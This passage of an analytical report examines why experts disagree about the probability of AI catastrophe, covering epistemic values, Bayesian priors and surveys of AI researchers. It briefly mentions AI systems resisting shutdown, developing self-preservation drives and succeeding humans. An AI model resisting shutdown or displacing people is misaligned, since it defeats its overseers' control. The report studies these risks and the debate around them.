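Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. This is unfair if it means that they reject probabilities for unique events, because they say they largely accept them in principle. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), by Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the forecasts on more practical grounds. It argued that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately,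 and that probabilities can complement tools such as scenario planning. But these arguments support forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favor, more than estimates of extinction risk.

Aryeh Englander made a stronger objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog that published the essay. He asked whether uncertainty about the risk also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander agreed with their recommendation of policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

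Decisions imply limits on the probability even when the decision-maker refuses to state a number. For example, a government that shared Ana's views about the costs and benefits of the safety test but rejected it would be acting as if the risk were below her threshold of 2%.

Another reader of the essay questioned what p(doom) measures. For asteroids, we can estimate how likely an impact is if nobody intervenes, then decide whether a defense is worthwhile. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. So someone who puts the risk at 1% because they expect governments to require safety tests can't use that 1% to argue against the tests.

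Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of evidence depends partly on a political value. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks the burden of proof falls on the companies creating the danger could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting and still want restrictions.

### Scientific values and epistemic risk

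Philosophers have long debated whether standards of evidence are themselves values. In a 1977 essay, Thomas Kuhn listed five values that guide scientists when they choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A theory is consistent if it contains no contradictions and fits accepted theories in other fields. A fruitful theory leads to new findings. Kuhn considered these objective grounds for choosing a theory, but he did not think they worked like rules. Two scientists can share all five and still choose differently, because they may interpret or weigh them differently.

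The two sides in the AI debate could differ in which qualities they value most in a theory. The skeptics' preference for slow change resembles a preference for consistency with what people already accept. The concerned rely on a broad theory that more capable agents tend to displace less capable ones, whether they are animals or machines. No theory can be best on every value, since a theory that covers more cases often fits each one less accurately.

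People may also differ in how they balance finding the truth against avoiding error, which William James called "two separable laws". Babic explains in a review of *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* that people who believe nothing avoid all error but never learn the truth, and that trying to learn it risks being wrong. Suppose believing a truth earns 1 point, believing a falsehood loses w points, and suspending judgment earns 0. Believing a claim is then worthwhile if its probability is above w / (1 + w), which is 50% if w is 1 and 80% if w is 4. Two people who are both 70% sure that advanced AI will seek power could therefore differ over whether to believe it.

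In the book that Babic reviewed, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers an explanation of why people have different credences. His earlier M-Phi post, *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020), describes a dispute between the uniqueness thesis, the view that any body of evidence permits only one rational response, and permissivism, the view that it can permit several. Pettigrew (2021) defends permissivism by arguing that rational people can have different attitudes to epistemic risk, the risk of having inaccurate credences, and that these attitudes lead them to choose different priors.

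A simplified example uses the Hurwicz criterion, a rule for choosing without probabilities. It gives the best possible result a weight of λ and the worst a weight of 1 − λ, so a higher λ means more willingness to take risks. A person who has no evidence yet must choose a credence in the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. Let q be their credence in whichever answer they consider more likely. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − q)² if that answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so they should minimize

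λ(1 − q)² + (1 − λ)q²

The minimum is at q = λ, or at 50% if λ is below one half, so a cautious person starts at 50%. Someone with a λ of 0.9 puts 90% on one of the answers, but the rule doesn't determine which, so their starting credence in catastrophe could be 10% or 90%. After evidence that favors catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 3, the cautious person would be at 75%, and the bolder one at either 25% or 96%.

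In this example, only a very bold person would start at 0.1%. That credence gets almost the full penalty if catastrophe happens, even though skeptics often seem more careful because they avoid dramatic claims. This does not show that skeptics are reckless, because their estimates already take some evidence into account. The result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If they count catastrophe as one of ten possible futures instead of one of two, the cautious person gives it 10% instead of 50%.

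Schwarz prefers to build the attitude to risk into the measure of accuracy. On his version, someone very averse to error would dislike giving a far-fetched possibility a credence of only 1%. Ideally, a person's degree of aversion should leave them only one prior. He objects that if the rule leaves people with a range of priors, a small change in attitude could lead to a dramatic change in belief that makes no sense. This matters for the AI debate because it is hard to see why someone should trust their own p(doom) if the same attitude would equally have permitted a very different one.

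If Pettigrew or Schwarz is right, the concerned and the skeptics could have the same evidence and moral values and still rationally disagree. Attitudes to epistemic risk concern how bad it is to be inaccurate, not how bad it would be for people to die. Whether to call these attitudes values depends on whether epistemic values are clearly distinct from moral ones.

### Can epistemic and moral values be kept apart?

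The case for a firm line has five steps.

1. A standard of evidence is epistemic if people who follow it are more likely to reach the truth, whatever else they want.
2. Some standards pass this test, such as agreement with observations and freedom from contradiction.
3. Moral and political aims don't pass it. Hoping that AI is safe does not make it more likely to be safe.
4. Moral aims can properly influence what people study and how much evidence they require before acting, but not what the evidence supports.
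5. Disagreements about standards of evidence are therefore separate from moral disagreements, and people could settle them by finding out which standards lead to the truth.

The philosopher Hugh Lacey defends something close to the fourth step. According to *Far From Value-Free*, he thinks moral and social values can inspire new methods and so lead to new theories, but should not count as grounds when people evaluate a theory empirically.

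Douglas's work on inductive risk challenges the same step. Suppose an evaluator must decide whether an ambiguous log entry shows a model resisting shutdown. If she worries more about missed dangers than about false alarms, she may reasonably record it as resistance. Her values then affect the data that Eva and Frank later read, even if both reason from them without bias.

Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, goes further and doubts that there is a firm line between the two kinds of values.

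1. Data alone never determine a theory, because a theory claims more than anyone has observed. Physicists observe signals in detectors, and the particles are their explanation of the signals.
2. People fill the gap with background assumptions and with further standards, such as simplicity and consistency with accepted theories.
3. None of these further standards is a sign of truth in every context. For example, consistency with accepted theories is a bad guide where those theories are wrong.
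4. Other standards can do the same job, and people's social aims affect which ones they use. Feminist scientists have valued novelty, theories that recognize many different kinds of things, and usefulness for human needs.
5. There is therefore no line between epistemic and other values that holds in every context.

The first two steps describe the AI debate well, since nobody has observed a superintelligent system. The third is also plausible, but it weakens the firm line less than it seems to. If a preference for slow change works only where the future resembles the past, then someone who relies on it for AI is assuming that the future will resemble the past, and evidence could show that this assumption is wrong.

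The argument depends on its fourth step. In Longino's example, feminist scientists valued novelty because existing theories had treated male superiority as natural. They thought these theories were probably mistaken, and they also wanted to stop them from justifying oppression. The factual and political reasons support the same standard, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. Similarly, someone who demands strong proof before believing an AI company's safety claims may think both that companies are biased and that the public should not bear the risk. These reasons can still be different, and we could test for this by asking whether the person would demand as much proof from a company whose product endangered only its owners.

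Longino thinks that criticism between people with different points of view can keep individual preferences out of shared knowledge, if their community has public forums for criticism, beliefs that change in response to it, shared public standards and equality of intellectual authority. She therefore does not treat all standards as equally good. The adversarial collaboration offered a forum and treated both groups as equals. But the participants' beliefs hardly changed, and they had no shared standard for weighing a theoretical argument against a historical frequency.

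Researchers could try to build a shared standard of evidence by testing many-step arguments and historical frequencies on questions that already have answers. They could collect old arguments of this kind about new technologies, along with frequencies that people could have used at the time, and hide how events turned out. Optimists and pessimists would then give probabilities based on each kind of evidence. If one kind reliably led to better forecasts, both sides would have a reason to trust it more. If they still weighed the two kinds differently after seeing the results, a difference in attitudes to epistemic risk, or in other values, would become a more plausible explanation.

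## Whether probability estimates and policy preferences come apart

Researchers can test whether optimists and pessimists differ in values before the two sides agree on standards of evidence. They can ask each person to estimate the risk and name a preferred policy. People with similar estimates should prefer similar policies if the dispute is about the size of the risk, but should often prefer different ones if it is about values.

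### Four combinations of answers

Ana, Ben and Carl gave such answers in the earlier example about a compulsory safety test. A fourth person, Gina, puts the risk at 1%, as Carl does, but thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay from the test. If the test halves the risk, it prevents an expected harm 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 times as large as the harm from the delay, so she supports it.

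| | Supports the precaution | Opposes the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| High estimate of the risk | Ana (10%): her estimate is enough to explain her view | Ben (10%): suggests that he minds the cost of caution more than Ana does, or the catastrophe less |
| Low estimate of the risk | Gina (1%): suggests that she thinks the catastrophe so bad that a small chance of it justifies the cost | Carl (1%): his estimate is enough to explain his view |

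If nearly everyone resembled Ana or Carl, differences in probability estimates would explain most of the disagreement about policy. If many people resembled Ben or Gina, that would be evidence of a disagreement over values, as the economists' opinions on the minimum wage were in 1996.

However, people can also give Ben's answers because they doubt that the precaution would work, as Dana did. Some think it would backfire because of competition between companies or countries. Suppose Hana thinks the risk is 20% if a careful company leads the field and 30% if a careless rival does, and gives the careful company a 60% chance of staying ahead. Her overall estimate is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30%, or 24%. If the careful company paused alone, she thinks its chance of leading would fall to 20%, which would raise the risk to 28% by her estimate. Hana opposes that pause because she thinks it would increase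 the danger, so caring more about extinction would make her oppose it more. She might still support a pause that also bound the rival, so a survey question about a pause has to specify who would stop.

Employment can also affect policy preferences, because a pause could cost a researcher at an AI company their income. If the researcher weighs that loss heavily, this report defines their preference as value-driven, even if they have the same moral principles as everyone else. Gina's answers also have other explanations, since someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may want slower progress because of fraud or unemployment.

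Wishful thinking can have the opposite effect and make people's probability estimates match their policy preferences. A researcher who wants faster progress may talk themselves into a low estimate, and the table would then group them with Carl. A close match between estimates and preferences is therefore weaker support for the evidence-driven explanation than it seems.

### The AI Impacts surveys

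The best data for this test come from AI Impacts, which surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the last round in September 2026. For that round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%, and AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake.

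Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that each respondent answers one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The general version, quoted earlier, is about extinction or similar disempowerment. Another adds a limit of 100 years, and the third is about harm caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 the median was 10% for one version and 5% for each of the other two.

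All respondents also estimate the chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. The table shows the main results from December 2024, as Portfolio reported them.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, general version | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
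| The same, all three versions together (1,489 answers) | Mean 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25% |
| Global pace of AI development over the next five years that would make the respondent most optimistic | Faster 34%, current 29%, slower 34% |
| Priority of AI safety research | 72% wanted more or much more of it |

The share who preferred a "much slower" pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. Researchers' support for safety research has grown over a longer period. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of the machine learning researchers in a separate survey wanted to give AI safety more priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The median estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 and 2023, so rising estimates probably don't explain this growth. But the 2021 paper's definition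 of safety included making systems robust and trustworthy, which people can want without fearing extinction.

A 10% response rate leaves room for bias, but Grace argues that the 2023 median was not the result of worried researchers responding at a higher rate. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

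Some of this bias would matter less for this test. If worried people are more likely to respond, the survey will include too many people with high risk estimates, but it may still be right about what share of them want slower progress. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. This gap is more serious because those researchers have the most to lose from a pause.

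### What the totals show

Accounts of the fourth round, such as Portfolio's, give the totals for each question but not how individuals combined their answers. Only 34% of respondents preferred a slower pace, but 51% put the risk at 10% or more. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace was among that 51%, the remaining 17% of respondents, a third of those who put the risk at 10% or more, did not prefer a slower pace.

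Similarly, 72% of respondents wanted more safety research and 49% put the risk below 10%, so at least 21% (72 + 49 − 100) held both views. These limits could be off by a few points because AI Impacts shows many questions to only a random fraction of respondents.

The next table shows two ways in which the answers about risk and pace could fit together. Both agree with the published totals.

| Estimate and preferred pace | If the two are unrelated | If they are as closely related as possible |
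|---|---|---|
| 10% or more, slower | 17% | 34% |
| 10% or more, not slower | 34% | 17% |
| Below 10%, slower | 17% | 0% |
| Below 10%, not slower | 32% | 49% |

Even the 17% of respondents who must be in the second row need not have unusual values. The political commentator Richard Hanania noted that a quarter of the estimates in this round were at or below 1%, half were at or below 10%, and a quarter were at or above 25%. If all the researchers had the same values and beliefs about policy, and wanted a slower pace whenever they put the risk above 20%, between a quarter and a half of them would prefer a slower pace. The actual share, 34%, is in that range. A researcher with an estimate of 15% would then be in the second row only because the table's cutoff between high and low is 10%.

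That explanation can be tested against researchers' individual answers. If only their risk estimates mattered, the third of researchers with the highest estimates would want slower progress, and the third with the lowest would want faster progress. Nobody who put the risk at 25% would want faster progress than someone who put it at 1%.

AI Impacts concluded from its 2023 survey that people usually have both high hopes and dire concerns about AI. Of the respondents, 68% thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. This compares two forecasts rather than a forecast and a policy preference, but it suggests that some people who want faster progress accept that it is dangerous.

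Whether such people welcome or fear AI could easily depend on their values. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey round, in which the median probability was 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. For someone who held both estimates and considered only these two outcomes, the expected harm and benefit would be equal if the bad outcome were four times as bad as the good one is good. They should fear AI if they thought the bad outcome was ten times as bad, and welcome it if they thought it was only twice as bad.

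### Running the test on the existing data

AI Impacts could use its own records to check how closely estimates and preferences are related. It has already published a reanalysis of the 2023 round with open-source code. It would be best to compare only people who answered the same version of the extinction question, since the wording affects the estimates, and to calculate the share who wanted a slower pace within each range of estimates, such as 1% to 5%. If that share rose from 10% of the least worried to 80% of the most worried, estimates and preferences would be closely linked. If it stayed near 34% in every range, something other than the estimates would have to explain the preferences.

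The survey is large enough to detect a moderate effect. If half of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction question also saw the question about pace, about 370 would fall on each side of the 10% line. By chance alone, the share wanting a slower pace would usually differ between the two groups by less than 7 percentage points.

Each respondent's answer about extremely bad outcomes is a second measure of their worry. If many people gave very different answers to the two questions, the estimates are noisy, which would make their link with policy preferences look weaker than it is. Grace also mentions a suspicion that some people write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Such a person would oppose costly precautions because they think the risk is far below 5%, but an analyst would count them as a Ben.

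Other research gives some support to that suspicion. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Anyone who acted on a 10% chance of extinction would probably name it first, unless they thought nothing could be done. But the study had a 4% response rate and a different sample, so it can't show how many people hold both views.

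Even a complete analysis would leave two problems. Respondents were asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and someone can hope for slower progress while opposing any law that would enforce it. Their answers may also reflect dangers other than extinction. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. AI Impacts would therefore have to check whether people with low extinction estimates who want slower progress are the ones most worried about misinformation.

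The data also don't include how much each person thinks a slower pace would reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues collected something closer to this in their Delphi study, which asked experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe both under business as usual and with mitigations. The experts put 18 of the 24 kinds of risk above 10% under business as usual but only 5 with mitigations, so on average they thought precautions would help a great deal. Researchers could distinguish Ben from Dana by asking each person for both estimates and a preferred policy.

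### Skeptics who want precautions

Rosenberg and colleagues found that many of the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". A third considered themselves concerned about the risk, even though their forecast technically put them among the skeptics.

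One participant thought policy should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%, because both are "too damn high". The two groups' median forecasts for such a disaster were close to these figures, at 1% and 32%. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 60% of them means 48 million expected deaths. A policy that removed a tenth of that risk would save an expected 4.8 million lives, which would justify a very large expense.

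But the two probabilities do not justify the same response to every proposal. Suppose a safety test and a ten-year ban on new models would each halve the risk. Someone who considers the catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as the test and 10 times as bad as the ban should support the test at any risk above 0.2% and the ban only above 20%. People with these values would support the test whether they put the risk at 1% or 25%, but would support the ban only if they put it at 25%. A poll of them would therefore find a large effect of risk estimates if it asked only about the ban, and no effect if it asked only about the test.

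This may partly explain why 72% of the AI Impacts respondents wanted more safety research and only 34% wanted a slower pace. More research requires little sacrifice, while slower progress would delay the benefits of AI and possibly help competitors. To find out how much probability estimates affect policy preferences, a survey should ask about several precautions that require very different sacrifices.

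The skeptics volunteered these remarks, so the remarks don't show how many skeptics would support any particular law. Still, they show that someone with a low estimate doesn't have to oppose precaution. One of Hanania's readers similarly argued that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for very similar policies, because in both cases people should try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

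Some low risk estimates already assume that regulation is likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 12% without regulation and 2% with it, and gives regulation a 90% chance. Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12%, or 3%. They want regulation because they think it would remove most of a 12% risk, but their 3% estimate makes them look like a skeptic who favors precaution because of their values.

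Surveys can avoid this confusion by specifying what people should assume about regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for the audience of a Harvard event, adding a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded". The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. The new wording may have raised the estimates, but the paper also attributes the gap to the audience having chosen to attend and to advances in AI since 2023.

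### Worried people who keep building AI

Some people who give high estimates work for the companies they are worried about. Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of doom at 10% to 25%, runs Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were racing recklessly to build systems they could not fully control, according to the Los Angeles Times. Evan Hubinger, who shares his worry, still works there.

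The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the Czech site SMARTmania covered in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

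Nanda and Ladish may have the same values. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks their safety work removes a thousandth of it. That lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which saves 800,000 lives in expectation. A colleague with the same values may think that safety work speeds up development or makes the company look more responsible than it is. If the colleague thinks these effects raise the risk by more than a thousandth, they should leave the company.

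Someone's job is also a poor guide to the policies they support. Amodei called for a slower pace of development on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about half, thought this did not go far enough. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much of the race is a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. Hana would disagree because she expects a careless rival to take over. That dispute is about what competitors would do, and the two sides could have the same values.

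Self-interest may still play a part. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. The interviews can't show how common this is, because Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, mostly those who had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The AI Impacts survey is better suited to detecting self-interest because it separates industry researchers from academics. If industry researchers wanted faster progress than academics with the same risk estimate, self-interest would be one explanation, though people who like fast progress may also choose to work in industry.

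### Asking the same people again

People in different groups may differ in ways nobody measured, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. Following the same people over time can reduce this problem, since a person's values probably change more slowly than their forecasts.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is well suited to testing whether people who change their forecasts also change their policy views. In its round of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. FRI could run the test by also asking panelists for their preferred policy in each round.

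Suppose a panelist opposed a pause when they put the risk at 5%, and still opposes it after raising their estimate to 30%. Either their threshold is above 30%, or they doubt that the pause would work. FRI could help tell which by asking how much they think the pause would reduce the risk. If they answered "by half", the pause would cut the risk by 15 percentage points, and to oppose it they would have to consider the catastrophe less than about seven times as bad as the pause (1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7). That would be much clearer evidence of a difference in values than their opposition alone.

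## Whether risk estimates track measured values

Someone who opposes a pause despite a high risk estimate may have unusual values, or doubts that nobody asked about. Instead of guessing, researchers can measure values directly, for example by asking people how much they care about equality or future generations, and then check whether people with different values give different probabilities of catastrophe. If they do, even among people who know the same things, hopes and fears may be influencing the estimates.

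### What a regression can show

The usual tool is regression, which fits an equation to many people's answers. Here it would be

log odds of catastrophe = a + b × values + c × knowledge + d × field + e × social circle + remainder

The coefficient b measures how much estimates differ between people with different values but the same knowledge, field and social circle. The left side uses log odds so that a step from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a step from 1% to 9%.

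A variable's standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. Researchers often rescale each variable so that its standard deviation is 1. A coefficient of 0.1 then means that people one standard deviation apart in values differ on average by a tenth of a standard deviation in their risk estimates.

As with caution, even a large b would be ambiguous, because values may shape beliefs, beliefs may shape values, or people may pick up both from their social circles.

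### Familiarity with safety research

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the sources of the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge.

Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then read a short text and rated the statements again.

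The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

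People who saw AI as a tool knew less about safety research. One concept in that research is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another concept is scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

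Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement. If so, the dispute is about evidence, and explaining the research to skeptics should narrow it. The statements that separated the clusters were also mostly factual. The statement closest to a moral value, that some AIs may be "moral patients" whose welfare matters, correlated little with the others.

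But a correlation of −0.23 means familiarity explains only about 5% of the variation in that belief. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.05 to −0.40.

Prior interest could also produce the pattern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who find the danger absurd. The safety researchers are an extreme case, because they chose to work on the problem. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. If these seven also knew instrumental convergence about two standard deviations better than everyone else, and familiarity made no difference among the rest, the whole sample would still show a correlation of about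 −0.2.

The seven probably don't explain the whole gap. None of them could have agreed that we can always turn AIs off, since their average was 1.29. If all of them knew scalable oversight well, removing them would raise the 15% to about 22%, still well below 41%. But this comparison is based on fewer than 20 people.

The reading exercise tested the information explanation more directly, because it assigned texts to participants at random. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The fourth, a WIRED article, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the rise was small enough that it could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since only 87 people reached the exercise and each text took less than five minutes to read. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 is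 stronger evidence, because its skeptics hardly changed their views after weeks of reading and discussion. However, a typical machine learning researcher who has never encountered the arguments might change their views more.

### What researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) ran a much larger survey, inviting 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analyzing 4,260 responses. UCL's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports the first findings, including that optimistic and pessimistic researchers hold different views on AI.

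*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked researchers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

The researchers' views differed more by belief in AGI than by workplace. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed, while hype was the main worry of 2% and 10%, respectively. Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A single difference in temperament would not easily explain why believers showed both more fear and more haste, but the pattern makes sense if people who doubt that AGI will arrive see little reason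 for either. The survey did not define AGI, though, and "inevitable" can express resignation as well as a forecast.

Company researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. They also named hype (7% versus 4%) and jobs (9% versus 7%) slightly more often.

These answers can't be used as probability estimates. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may still name misinformation because it is happening now. The questions were also only about AI, so the answers can't show whether people's wider values influence their beliefs about it.

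### Political ideology and cultural worldview

Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, ran a regression similar to the one described earlier, covering 2,199 scientists at American institutions who had published AI-related research. The scientists rated how likely AI was to worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties and displace workers. The predictors included political ideology, news habits, research field and deference to scientific authority, which Bao measured by agreement that "scientists know best what is good for the public".

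Scientists who were more conservative on social issues saw less risk (coefficient −0.11). The coefficients were −0.07 for economic conservatism and −0.09 for deference to scientific authority. Attention to political news was a stronger predictor, at 0.16. Together, all the predictors explained 10.2% of the variation in perceived risk.

These links are far too weak to explain the gap between the concerned and the skeptics. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the middle half of estimates ran from 1% to 25%. If social conservatism were linked to those estimates as strongly as to Bao's risk ratings, two researchers two standard deviations apart in conservatism would differ in their odds by a factor of about 1.8, as with estimates of 10% and 16%. At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the two groups' odds differed by a factor of 210.

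Among the general public, values matter more. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and measured four cultural values: individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and techno-skepticism. Their model explained 26% of the variation in how much people thought AI would benefit society, and 11% without the direct links from the values.

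Part of that difference may come from how O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured techno-skepticism. One of their four statements was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is a belief about the world more than a value. Someone who agrees with it will naturally expect less benefit from AI. They also assume in their model that values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse, and acknowledge that models with different links could fit the same data. The assumption is reasonable for adults who rarely thought about AI in 2021, but less so for people who have spent years working on its dangers.

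Their respondents who avoided risks in everyday life were more supportive of AI, which counts against the idea that people concerned about AI are simply cautious. Egalitarians were also more supportive, although they tend to distrust other new technologies.

Studies disagree about which political side worries more about AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarizes surveys in which conservatives were more apprehensive, the opposite of what Bao found among scientists. The University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026) concluded from a survey of 2,519 American adults that AI is not a polarized issue, although the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* reports that ideology predicts views of climate science much better than views of AI science. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust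 AI scientists less than climate experts*, ideology explained 31% of the variation for climate science and 2% to 7% for AI.

The table compares these effects. The outcomes differ, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Predictor | Outcome | People | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology and attitudes to scientific authority (Bao) | Perceived social risks of AI | AI scientists | 4.6% |
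| Attention to political and science news (Bao) | Perceived social risks of AI | AI scientists | 3.5% |
| Research field and collaboration (Bao) | Perceived social risks of AI | AI scientists | 0.7% |
| Familiarity with instrumental convergence (Field) | Belief that catastrophic risks are overstated | AI experts | 5% |
| Four cultural values (O’Shaughnessy and colleagues) | Perceived benefit of AI to society | American adults | 15% |
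| Political ideology (ScienceBlog) | Views of AI scientists | American adults | 2–7% |

Bao entered values into the regression before news habits and professional traits, so any variation that values share with those factors counts toward values. Among AI experts, values and knowledge therefore both seem to matter little, and about equally. Among the public, too, knowledge is not consistently linked to seeing more or less risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, but in the surveys in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, people with less education were more apprehensive.

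Trust is harder to compare. Deference to scientific authority is a form of trust, and its coefficient in Bao's regression was about as large as the coefficients for ideology. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses perceived risk and trust in government, in AI companies and in the technology to predict support for slowing AI development. That design can show whether trust and perceived risk are each associated with support for slowing AI, but not whether trust changes how risky people think AI is.

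None of the outcomes in the table is a probability of extinction. Political ideology may also be the wrong value to measure, because neither liberals nor conservatives have an obvious political reason to think extinction more likely.

### People who would accept replacement by AI

A survey can also miss a disagreement about which outcomes are bad. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that AI will eventually take over from humans and people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring his own species when Musk worried about digital minds replacing humans.

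Suppose Iris and Jonas both see a 30% chance that people will peacefully hand the world over to AI and die out, and a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone. Iris thinks both outcomes would be terrible, so her p(doom) is 32%. Jonas thinks the peaceful succession would be fine, so his is 2%. They agree on both forecasts, but her odds of doom are 23 times his.

If someone asked Iris and Jonas for the probability of human extinction, both would say 32%. The 2023 collaboration's central question was also about human extinction, so differing attitudes to AI replacing humans can't easily explain the gap it found. The collaboration also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, without assuming that this would be bad, so Iris and Jonas could have given the same date.

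AI Impacts may already have data that would reveal people like Jonas, because its survey asks about extinction and extremely bad outcomes separately, and Jonas would give a much higher number for extinction than for extremely bad outcomes. But the survey gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, which might lead him to change his answer. Careless answers would also create the same kind of gap.

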